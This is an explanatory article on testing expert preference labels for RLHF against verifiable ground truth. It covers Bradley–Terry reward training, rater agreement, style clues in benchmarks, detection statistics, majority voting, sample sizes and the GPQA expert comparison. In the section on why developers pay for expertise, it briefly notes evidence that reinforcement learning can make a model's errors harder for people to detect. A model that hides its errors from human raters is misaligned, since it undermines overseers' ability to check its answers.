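# Testing expert preference labels against verifiable ground truth

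## What a preference label is, and what it means for one to be accurate

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. It learns to do this from huge collections of human writing, and it reproduces the false and harmful patterns in that writing along with the rest. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. Often, a person reads a question and two answers from the model and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and the person is called a rater or annotator.

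For questions in medicine, law, science and programming, developers often pay people trained in the field to rate answers, on the assumption that experts judge more accurately than other people. Testing that assumption requires a definition of an accurate preference. The definition is not obvious, because preferring the shorter of two correct answers is neither right nor wrong.

### From two answers to a training signal

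Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and a rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A gives the correct figure in one dry sentence. Answer B gives twice that figure in warm, well-organized prose with a list of precautions.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters compare answers. Second, where several raters have judged the same pair, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the labels to train a second model, called the reward model, to score any answer. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the original model, making it more likely to produce answers that score well. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the original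 model on the labels directly.

The step from labels to scores often runs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe as a standard choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual label. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater marked A and 1.31 if the rater marked B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. The penalty depends only on the scores and the label, not on which dose is correct, so a label for B raises the score of the doubled dose and lowers the score of the correct one.

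If two of three raters miss an error, a majority vote discards the third rater's correct label before training begins. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed about a pair as when they had agreed, even when training used every individual label.

### Why developers pay for expertise

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data, and gives expert labels and fact-checking as remedies. An older experiment suggests why the problem persists. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) measured how far ten types of error accounted for annotators' overall scores. Refusals to answer carried the most weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies carried much less. The answers came from models that are now several generations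 old, so the weights may have changed.

As models improve, raters also have to be better to be useful. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of automatic scoring, reports that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality labels can still improve them. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. Where a program can check the answer, as with the final result of a mathematics problem, developers can reward the model for being right and rely less on reward models. Expert labels are therefore most useful where no automatic check exists, which is also where their quality is hardest to judge.

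### Knowledge, values and taste

Suppose a pharmacist and a layperson label the painkiller pair and disagree. They may disagree because only the pharmacist knows the dose. This difference in knowledge bears on ground truth, which is a fact about which answer is correct that doesn't depend on the opinion of the rater being tested. In the simplest case, a rater's accuracy is the share of their labels that match ground truth. But the two people might both know the dose and disagree because of their values, such as whether a chatbot should give out doses, or their taste, such as whether it should chat or get to the point. If values or taste explain the pharmacist's choice, the pharmacist's label is no more accurate than the layperson's.

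Much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data comes from taste. Zhang and colleagues studied two collections with several raters per pair and found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Preferred length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Both collections consist largely of open-ended everyday requests, so errors would presumably matter more among hard technical questions. Even so, a disagreement between two raters is weak evidence of what either of them knows.

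Experts can also disagree with one another because their values differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to mental-health messages on eight factors, after practicing together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 is poor. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 on that factor, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy.

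Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to clinical philosophies of this kind. This explanation fits the disagreement about boundaries very well. It fits less well for the factor they called correctness, meaning conformity with clinical evidence. Reliability was also only 0.20 for that factor, but one or more of the psychiatrists may have been mistaken.

Some labels may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled opinion and construct one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

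### What the developer is asking the rater for

Whether a label should be judged by its accuracy depends on the job the developer has given the rater. Coyne describes three such jobs: extension, authority and evidence.

In the extension model, raters choose as the developer would have chosen. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used candidates' agreement with them, with a soft threshold of 75%, to select raters. A score on this kind of screening measures agreement with the developer, so it measures accuracy only to the extent that the developer is right.

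In the authority model, raters have the authority to decide what the system should do because of the people they represent, like members of a small legislature. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but the raters are voting on how the chatbot should behave, and that vote can be unwise or unpopular without being inaccurate.

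In the evidence model, raters inform the developer about a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether an answer about medication dosage is correct. The developer has reason to choose raters for their knowledge and defer to them, and an accuracy test makes sense because the label can be compared with the fact. Coyne also counts labels about what a community finds offensive as evidence. Those labels also concern a fact, but it is about people's opinions, and a medical degree gives raters no obvious advantage in guessing it.

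A developer who simply wants true answers might seem to be using raters both as an extension and as evidence. Coyne allows for this case. If the designers themselves want to track an objective standard, they should choose raters for their ability to track it, and the accuracy test applies again.

A single label often has to serve all of these purposes. InstructGPT's instructions asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whose standard to apply. A test of accuracy must therefore either use pairs in which the facts alone determine the better answer or ask the rater only about the facts.

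### Physicians and laypeople on the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three chatbots to each of 30 posts from a public medical forum. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written each one. These are scores rather than pairwise labels, but the same question applies to them.

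| Average score (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

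Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians distinguished clearly between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably and with little difference between them. The claim that the physicians saw a difference in quality that the laypeople missed goes further than this conclusion.

The scores do not support that. The laypeople's average scores for actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take) varied more between chatbots than the physicians' average scores for accuracy, and both ranked the chatbots in the same order. The laypeople's scores for ease of understanding ranked them in the reverse order. Only the trustworthiness scores were nearly the same for every chatbot, which is worrying if patients act on trust. But the two groups answered different questions, because nobody asked the laypeople to judge medical accuracy.

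Nor did the study have an independent answer for the forum posts. The physicians' scores may well lie closer to the truth, and most people would bet on it. They might also reflect a shared professional liking for fuller answers, and the study offers no way to tell. The consistency of the two panels does not help either: the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. (Averaging over ten people lifts such a figure more than averaging over five, so the individual physician was probably the steadier judge.)

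The same difficulty arises with actual preference labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint, examines MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 of these pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those 2,885 pairs. If such a pair had a single correct answer, one group was wrong, and the labels cannot show which. Across the whole collection, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

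### Raters who agree and are wrong together

Without ground truth, annotation teams tend to rely on agreement between raters. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence that labels are valid, since raters can misread the task in the same way or share a flawed assumption. Coyne is more lenient and takes agreement on factual matters to suggest that raters are converging on a real standard.

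An invented example shows where the lenient view fails. Three generalists label ten pairs of answers, each containing one correct answer. They all label seven pairs correctly. In the other three pairs, the wrong answer repeats a popular misconception, and all the generalists prefer it. Any two of them agree on all ten pairs, but each is right on only seven. Their majority vote is also right on seven, and adding more raters with the same misconception would not change that.

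Suppose three specialists each mislabel a different one of ten pairs. Any two of them agree on only eight pairs, but each is right on nine, and their majority vote is right on all ten. A developer who hired labelers based on how often they agree with each other would choose the generalists instead.

Agreement suggests that raters are right if they make mistakes independently, but they don't when they share a common misconception. Even perfect agreement therefore puts no upper limit on their error rate. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a lower limit. If two raters choose opposite answers to a question with one correct answer, one of them must be wrong, so two raters who disagree on a fifth of such questions have an average error rate of at least a tenth.

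### Where an independent answer can come from

Teams often treat expert annotations as "gold labels" and score everyone else against them. Using this method to test the experts themselves is circular, because agreement among experts shows only that they think alike. Harvey and colleagues also point out that if ground truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotation. Tests of expert raters therefore have to use the limited set of questions whose true answers can be established by other means.

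Known-answer items are questions or pairs of answers whose correct label the tester fixes before any rater sees them, though the tester's answer key can contain mistakes. Planted errors are mistakes the tester puts into otherwise sound work to see whether raters find them. Resolved outcomes are events that are unknown when the rater judges but later show which judgment was right. Skilled non-experts are able, motivated people without training in the field, who in some tests may search the web. Comparing experts with them helps to show how much of the experts' accuracy comes from that training and how much any clever person could match with effort.

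## How to score a rater against the truth

Most questions with known answers come from exams, quizzes or programming contests, where each question has one short solution. To test a preference label, the tester has to pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Turning a question into a pair

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for any question whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues designed it to test model judges, which are language models that compare answers, but it suits human raters too. One strong model answers the same question several times, and a program marks each attempt against the known solution. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the question is dropped. Otherwise, a right attempt and a wrong one make a pair. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and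 42 on programming.

Both answers come from the same model for two reasons. Different models write in different styles, so a rater could learn to recognise the better model without checking the facts. A weaker model's mistakes may also be too obvious to test the rater.

The marking program can introduce clues to which answer is labeled correct. Tan and colleagues found that theirs sometimes rejected correct solutions for small formatting faults, which would have let a judge pick the "right" answer by its format. They had a second model mark the answers too, and discarded those on which it disagreed with the program. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 32 attempts per question and generally dropped questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. When a model rarely gets a multiple-choice question right, its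 correct answers may be guesses supported by nonsensical reasoning. An expert who rejected such an answer for its reasoning would be marked wrong.

When no program can check the answers to a question, the tester can insert an error into a correct answer and so know exactly where the error is. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one by hand. Frick and colleagues object that artificial errors may not look like the ones models make on their own, so a rater's score on artificial errors may not carry over to ordinary work.

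Three non-expert annotators agreed with Findeis and colleagues' answer key on 76.83% of the judgments in which they chose a winner. They marked the other 18% of judgments as ties. If a coin toss had settled every tie, their accuracy would have been about 72%. Comparing a group that may skip difficult pairs with one that must guess is therefore misleading, and it is simpler to require everyone to choose.

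The tester also hides which model wrote each answer and randomises the order of the answers, since some raters favour whichever comes first or second. Tan and colleagues give a model judge every pair in both orders and count it as right only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that tosses a coin each time scores 25%, not 50%. People would remember a pair they had already seen, so a test of human raters usually has to show each person only one order.

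Finally, the instructions must tell raters what to judge. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) has guidelines for real preference work that tell annotators to favour factually correct answers, and also better formatting when the user hasn't asked for a format. A rater who follows such guidelines could knowingly choose a well-formatted answer with a small error. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants each chose five times between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and they preferred the false one in 273 of 400 cases. Some may have believed it, while others may have just wanted a more informative answer. A test of accuracy should ask which answer is correct and use two answers that are equally informative.

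### When style gives the answer away

The painkiller pair in the previous section would make a poor test item because a rater who likes short answers would choose correctly without knowing anything about the drug.

The same fault can run through an entire collection. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions. Its test is a simple statistical classifier that looks at six surface features of an answer:

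- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are
- how varied they are

Without access to the question, the classifier tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. One reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The leak is worse in MedHallu, a medical collection, where the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 82% of the time.

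Pairing each correct answer with a single wrong one removes some clues. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reports that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, the reply from the benchmark's creators, explains that several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. That strategy doesn't work on pairs, but negations and hedges remain as clues.

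Hiding the question is a good check on any test, though a high score without it doesn't always mean that the items are bad. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or they might infer that the question is about recycling and choose it for the right reason, which takes some knowledge.

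Style clues distort the gap between experts and non-experts as well as their scores. If style points to the correct answer, the gap shrinks, because the clue helps raters who don't know the answer more than those who do. If style points to the wrong answer, the gap probably grows, because raters without the knowledge have little else to judge by.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in reward models. Each correct and each incorrect answer was written in three styles, which were short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gave nine pairings per question. One leading reward model of the time chose the correct answer 89.0% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. *Patterning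 in Practice* (2026) describes this pattern as the mark of a scorer that relies on length or formatting. Another model in the same test did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A tester could use the same nine pairings with people to measure how much each group's accuracy depends on style.

Two answers from the same model can still differ in length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, uses only length. Its accuracy averaged 46% across their five sets of questions, close to chance, but was only 31% on one set of programming problems. A score that far below half also shows that length helps identify the correct answer, since a rater who reversed the baseline's choices would be right on about 69% of those pairs.

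If matching fails, the tester can delete the worst pairs. *Judging by the Cover* removes pairs until the six features are nearly useless, which leaves 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and lowers the classifier's score to 52.2%. The tester can also keep all the pairs and estimate the influence of style statistically. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) does this by adding features such as the difference in length to the model that predicts which answer wins, and finds that length matters most. Deleting pairs leaves less data, while the statistical correction depends on the tester listing the right features.

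Tone belongs on that list, because *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. The position of the error may matter too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading and found that they often decided before reaching the end, skipping an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. If all the errors are in the last paragraph, the test measures whether raters read to the end as well as what they know.

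### What disagreement says about the expert advantage

Suppose an expert and a non-expert label the same 100 pairs. Each pair has one correct answer, and neither rater may mark a tie. They agree on 70 pairs. On those they are either both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't affect the difference in their accuracy. On the remaining 30 pairs, exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right on 18 and the non-expert on 12, the expert advantage is 6 percentage points.

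More generally, let c be the share of pairs that both raters label correctly, d the share on which they disagree, and w the share of those disagreements in which the expert is right. Then:

expert accuracy = c + dw

non-expert accuracy = c + d(1 − w)

expert advantage = d(2w − 1)

In the example, d is 0.30 and w is 0.6, so the expert's advantage is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. If w were 0.5, the advantage would be zero, because the expert and the non-expert would be right equally often. They would still choose differently on 30 pairs in every 100, and a developer looking only at the labels might conclude that the expert was seeing something the non-expert had missed.

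The expert advantage can never exceed d, so the formula gives an upper bound even without an answer key. In Jha's study of MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. If every one of those pairs had a single correct answer, the experts' advantage on them was at most 9.2 points, and only if they were right in every disagreement. If they were right in 70% of the disagreements, it would be 3.7 points.

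The formula can also save work. To measure the advantage, a tester needs to establish the correct answer only for the pairs on which the raters disagree. This is valuable if finding the truth means running an experiment or searching the literature for a day. However, the tester doesn't learn how accurate the raters are overall. An advantage of 6 points could mean 78% against 72%, or 58% against 52%, and a developer might reasonably refuse to pay for either rater's labels in the second case.

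### Finding errors without raising false alarms

In some tests, the rater sees a single answer and judges whether it contains an error. The detection rate is the share of flawed answers the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound answers the rater flags. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a rater who flags every answer will catch every flawed one.

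Compare two raters who each see 100 flawed and 100 sound answers:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80% | 50% | 62% | 0.84 |
| Rater B | 50% | 10% | 83% | 1.28 |

Rater A finds 30 more errors but also flags 40 more sound answers. The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), separates a rater's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones from their willingness to flag. The formula is:

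d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The z of 50% is 0, the z of 80% is 0.84, and the z of 10% is −1.28. Rater A therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and rater B has a d′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. A rater who cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart has a d′ of zero, no matter how often they flag answers.

The formula is based on the idea that each answer seems more or less suspicious to the rater. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound answers and another, with a higher average, for flawed ones. The rater flags any answer whose suspicion is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but it doesn't change d′, the distance between the two curves.

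Under this model, the tester can calculate what would happen if the raters changed their thresholds. If rater B flagged half of all sound answers, as rater A does, B would detect 90% of the errors, compared with A's 80%. If A flagged as few sound answers as B does now, A would detect only 33% of the errors. A hospital that cares mostly about missed errors might prefer A's current results, but it would do better to hire B and ask B to flag more. These figures assume that the bell curves have the same width, which may not be true for real raters, so a report should always give the rates at which a rater flags errors and sound answers along with d′.

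The model can also be used to predict the accuracy of preference labels from this kind of test. A rater choosing between a flawed and a sound answer needs no threshold, because they reject whichever seems more suspicious. The difference between two impressions has √2 times the standard deviation of a single impression, so the expected accuracy on pairs is the share of the bell curve below d′/√2. This gives about 72% for rater A and 82% for rater B. Rater B should therefore produce the better preference labels, despite finding fewer errors when checking answers one at a time.

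### One expert or several non-experts

For the price of one expert label, developers may be able to buy several non-expert labels and take the majority vote, so they rarely have to choose between one expert and one non-expert.

If seven raters are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least four of them are. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct labels are 26.8%, 29.8%, 18.5% and 4.9%, which add up to 80%. Seven such raters therefore match one expert who is right 80% of the time, while three reach only 72%. The comparison should also allow for panels of experts, since three independent experts at 80% would reach 90%.

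Majority voting helps less when raters' errors aren't independent. Suppose seven raters are each right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, which make up 70% of the work, and 30% of the time on pairs where the wrong answer repeats a popular belief. Each rater's overall accuracy is 65%. The majority is right on 97% of the ordinary pairs but only 13% of the misleading ones, where it does worse than a single rater. Its overall accuracy is 71%, well short of the 80% expected if the raters' errors were independent, and even a very large panel would reach only 70%.

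Majority voting makes a panel less accurate than its members when each member is right less than 50% of the time. Seven independent raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 29% of the time. A comparison of one expert with a panel should use votes that real people cast on the same pairs, because calculating the panel's accuracy from its members' average assumes that they judge independently, which the test needs to check.

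### What label errors do to a reward model

In the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, let g be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the incorrect one. The probability that a rater chooses the correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^−g).

Suppose raters choose correctly on a share a of many similar pairs, and the reward model predicts a correct choice with probability p. Averaged over these pairs, the training penalty from the previous section is:

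−a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals a. With enough data, the reward model therefore learns to predict the raters' actual rate of success, and the gap it learns is:

g = ln(a / (1 − a))

| Accuracy of the labels | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

A drop in accuracy from 80% to 65% cuts the score gap by more than half, though the correct answer still scores higher. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how a change in the gap affects accuracy. If a simulated labeler treats every difference in quality as half its real size, its accuracy falls to 75% on pairs it previously labelled correctly 90% of the time.

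Labels that are right 65% of the time might come from careful raters judging close calls or careless raters judging easy ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, when the rater's attention is unknown, preference labels can be used to estimate only the product of that attention and the difference in quality. Giving experts and non-experts the same pairs solves this problem when comparing the two groups, because the difference in quality is then the same for both.

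If the errors are random, more data can make up for them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free version. Results still followed the same general relation to the amount of data, although the fit was slightly looser and more samples were probably needed. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) replaced a share of the comparisons behind a ranking with coin tosses. When the remaining comparisons had little noise, the ranking stayed within a strict accuracy target with up to 40% coin tosses, which add wrong labels on only about a fifth of comparisons because a coin is right half the time. When the remaining comparisons were very noisy, the ranking never reached the target.

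Random error still greatly increases the number of labels a developer needs. To be equally confident in the majority verdict on a pair, the developer needs a number of independent labels approximately proportional to a(1 − a) / (a − ½)², where a is the raters' accuracy. By this approximation, raters who are 65% accurate must supply nearly six times as many labels as raters who are 80% accurate.

More data cannot correct systematic error, in which raters tend to make the same mistake on the same type of pair. For example, two groups of raters could both be right 80% of the time. The first group's mistakes are random, so its labels produce a reward gap of 1.39 on every type of pair. The second group is right on 95% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of pairs involving a popular misconception, which are a fifth of the total. Its labels produce a gap of 2.94 on the ordinary pairs and −1.39 on the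 others, so the reward model learns to reward the misconception. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two groups, so a test should report accuracy separately for each type of error.

Raters' factual errors can also let their style preferences outweigh correctness. Suppose raters choose the correct one of two similarly written answers 65% of the time, and the fuller one of two equally correct answers 75% of the time. The corresponding gaps in reward are 0.62 and 1.10. If the reward model adds the two effects together, a full but wrong answer scores 0.48 higher than a brief correct one. If raters are instead right about the facts 80% of the time and have the same taste for fullness, the correct answer scores 0.29 higher, and the developer's model learns to give that answer instead.

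Real preference labels can contain systematic errors. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes a less obvious source of error. When raters differ in how attentive they are, the Bradley–Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. In the paper's evidence, the sensitivity of raters' choices to quality varied sixfold.

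### How many judgments a test needs

Small tests can easily show an apparent expert advantage by chance. In the example with 100 pairs, the expert was right in 18 of the 30 disagreements. If the two raters were equally accurate, the expert would still do at least this well about 18% of the time.

Suppose experts are really right 80% of the time and non-experts 70%, and each group labels its own separate set of pairs. The usual approximation for the number of judgments needed in each group is:

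n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)²

This comes to about 290 judgments per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling 78% from 72% takes about 810 judgments per group.

The labels have to be independent judgments, and 290 labels from ten people are not. A rater who misunderstands one topic will mislabel several pairs about it, and several raters will mislabel a confusing pair. If each of ten experts labels 29 pairs, and the correctness of any two labels from the same person has a correlation of just 0.05, the 290 labels carry about as much information as 121 independent ones.

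*ProactBench* (2026) reports a human study of 144 comparisons by eight raters, covering only 45 items. Raters preferred one type of answer 79.9% of the time. To calculate the uncertainty, the study repeatedly resampled whole items, together with all their ratings, and obtained a range of 74.1% to 85.5%. This range accounts for variation among items but not among raters, so another eight people might give a result outside it more often than the range implies. A comparison of experts with non-experts needs to account for both.

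Giving both groups the same pairs usually reduces the number of pairs required. Some pairs are easier than others for everyone. With separate sets, one group may draw more of the easy ones, and the test needs extra data to average out that difference. With shared pairs, both groups face the same difficulty, and only the pairs they disagree on affect the comparison. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, a 10-point advantage means the experts are right in three quarters of those disagreements, and about 155 pairs are enough to detect it. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 38% of pairs. The test then needs nearly 300 pairs, and sharing them barely reduces the number required.

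The tester still needs several people in each group. If one doctor and one layperson label all 155 pairs, the result can show that this doctor is more accurate than this layperson, but it is very weak evidence about doctors in general.

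## Experts against skilled non-experts with web search

Testers compare experts with skilled non-experts, such as scientists from another field, to separate the value of the experts' training from their general ability. They often let the non-experts search the web, as a developer who hired them probably would. If a physicist with a search engine can label chemistry answers as accurately as a chemist, the developer doesn't need to hire a chemist to label them.

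### Setting up the comparison

The tester starts with questions from one field that have known answers and recruits experts in that field. But a chemist who studies polymers may do little better than a physicist on a question about enzymes, so a test that accepts anyone with a chemistry doctorate will probably find a smaller expert advantage than one that gives each question to a specialist.

The tester then recruits the non-experts. Doctoral students from other fields are a good choice because they can read a scientific paper and are used to working on a problem for hours. If the tester recruits from the general public, the gap between experts and non-experts will also reflect differences in schooling and persistence.

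Both groups should answer the same items in the same format, with the same rules on search, time and pay. A long time limit mainly helps the non-experts, since an expert may know the answer at once. Flat hourly pay gives people little reason to persist with a hard question or to cheat, and a bonus for correct answers gives them more reason to do both.

The fullest version of the test has four groups: experts and non-experts, each with and without search. Suppose the experts score 70% without search and 85% with it, while the non-experts score 50% and 60%. The expert advantage is then 20 points if nobody can search, 25 if everyone can, 35 if only the experts can, and 10 if only the non-experts can. All four figures describe the same people and the same questions, so an expert advantage is hard to interpret unless the tester states who the comparison group was and what tools it could use.

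In this example, search helps the experts more. That could easily happen in practice, because experts know which terms to search for and which results to distrust. If everyone in a test uses search, the test cannot show how much search contributed to either group's score.

### The GPQA study

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. It is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be too hard for an outsider to answer by searching. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, who test models on part of the set in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), report that the full set has 448 questions and that the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on each with web access. According to a critical blog post, From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning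 benchmark*, the non-experts were doctoral candidates in other fields with an incentive to do well.

The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%, a gap of 31 points. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The non-experts were able and motivated, but after half an hour of searching they scored only 9 points above chance.

Many accounts also give the experts a second score, 74%. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, describes it as the experts' score after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect, while Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the adjustment as discounting flawed questions. If LabIndex's description is right, the 74% is useful for judging the answer key, because an expert who sees the official answer and admits a mistake is endorsing the key. For judging raters, the fair comparison is the experts'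 unadjusted 65% against the non-experts' 34%, because a developer trains on the labels that experts submit, mistakes included, and the 34% does not appear to include a similar allowance.

A preference label involves two answers instead of four, which changes the numbers. Suppose that each person either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among the options, and let k be the share of questions they know. Then:

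accuracy with four options = k + (1 − k) / 4

accuracy with two options = k + (1 − k) / 2

The experts' score of 65% on four-option questions implies that they knew 53% of the answers, and the non-experts' score of 34% implies that they knew 12%. On pairs, the experts would be right about 77% of the time and the non-experts about 56%, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 21. That is still a large difference for training, because under the earlier approximation for random, independent errors, a developer would need more than 25 times as many labels from non-experts as from experts to be equally confident in a majority verdict.

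The gap between experts and non-experts could be smaller or larger on real preference pairs than on multiple-choice questions. A non-expert who cannot produce a derivation may still be able to follow two of them and spot the one that contains an error. But a capable model's wrong answer, unlike a bare multiple-choice option, comes with a fluent argument that could mislead a non-expert.

The 31-point gap also comes from questions written to defeat people with search engines, so GPQA can show that experts have a large advantage on some questions, but not how common such questions are in a developer's preference data.

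### Choosing the questions that experts got right

Many later studies use only Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, describes these as the questions that the expert validators answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. This filter is sensible because an answer key is more likely to be right if two experts independently arrive at it. However, these experts' and non-experts' scores on Diamond can't measure the expert advantage, because their answers determined which questions were selected.

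Suppose experts and non-experts are equally good, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. The tester keeps a question if two experts both get it right and at least two of three non-experts get it wrong.

- Both experts are right on 0.6² = 36% of questions.
- All three non-experts are wrong on 0.4³ = 6.4% of questions.
- Exactly one non-expert is right on 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8% of questions.

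The filter therefore keeps 36% × 35.2%, or about 13%, of the questions. The experts score 100% on these because the tester discarded every question that either expert missed. The non-experts score one third of 28.8, divided by 35.2, or about 27%. The filter thus gives the experts an apparent 73-point advantage over non-experts of equal ability. If the tester gave the surviving questions to new experts and non-experts, both groups would again score 60%.

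The filter also exaggerates a real advantage. If every question were equally hard and experts and non-experts had GPQA's overall accuracies of 65% and 34%, the filtered scores would be 100% and 20%, so a 31-point advantage would look like 80 points. Real questions differ, and the filter partly selects those on which training does help, but the original scores mix the effect of training with luck.

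OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions as a baseline for its o1 model (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). They scored just under 70%, according to the news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. LabIndex gives the original validators' accuracy on the same subset as 81.3%.

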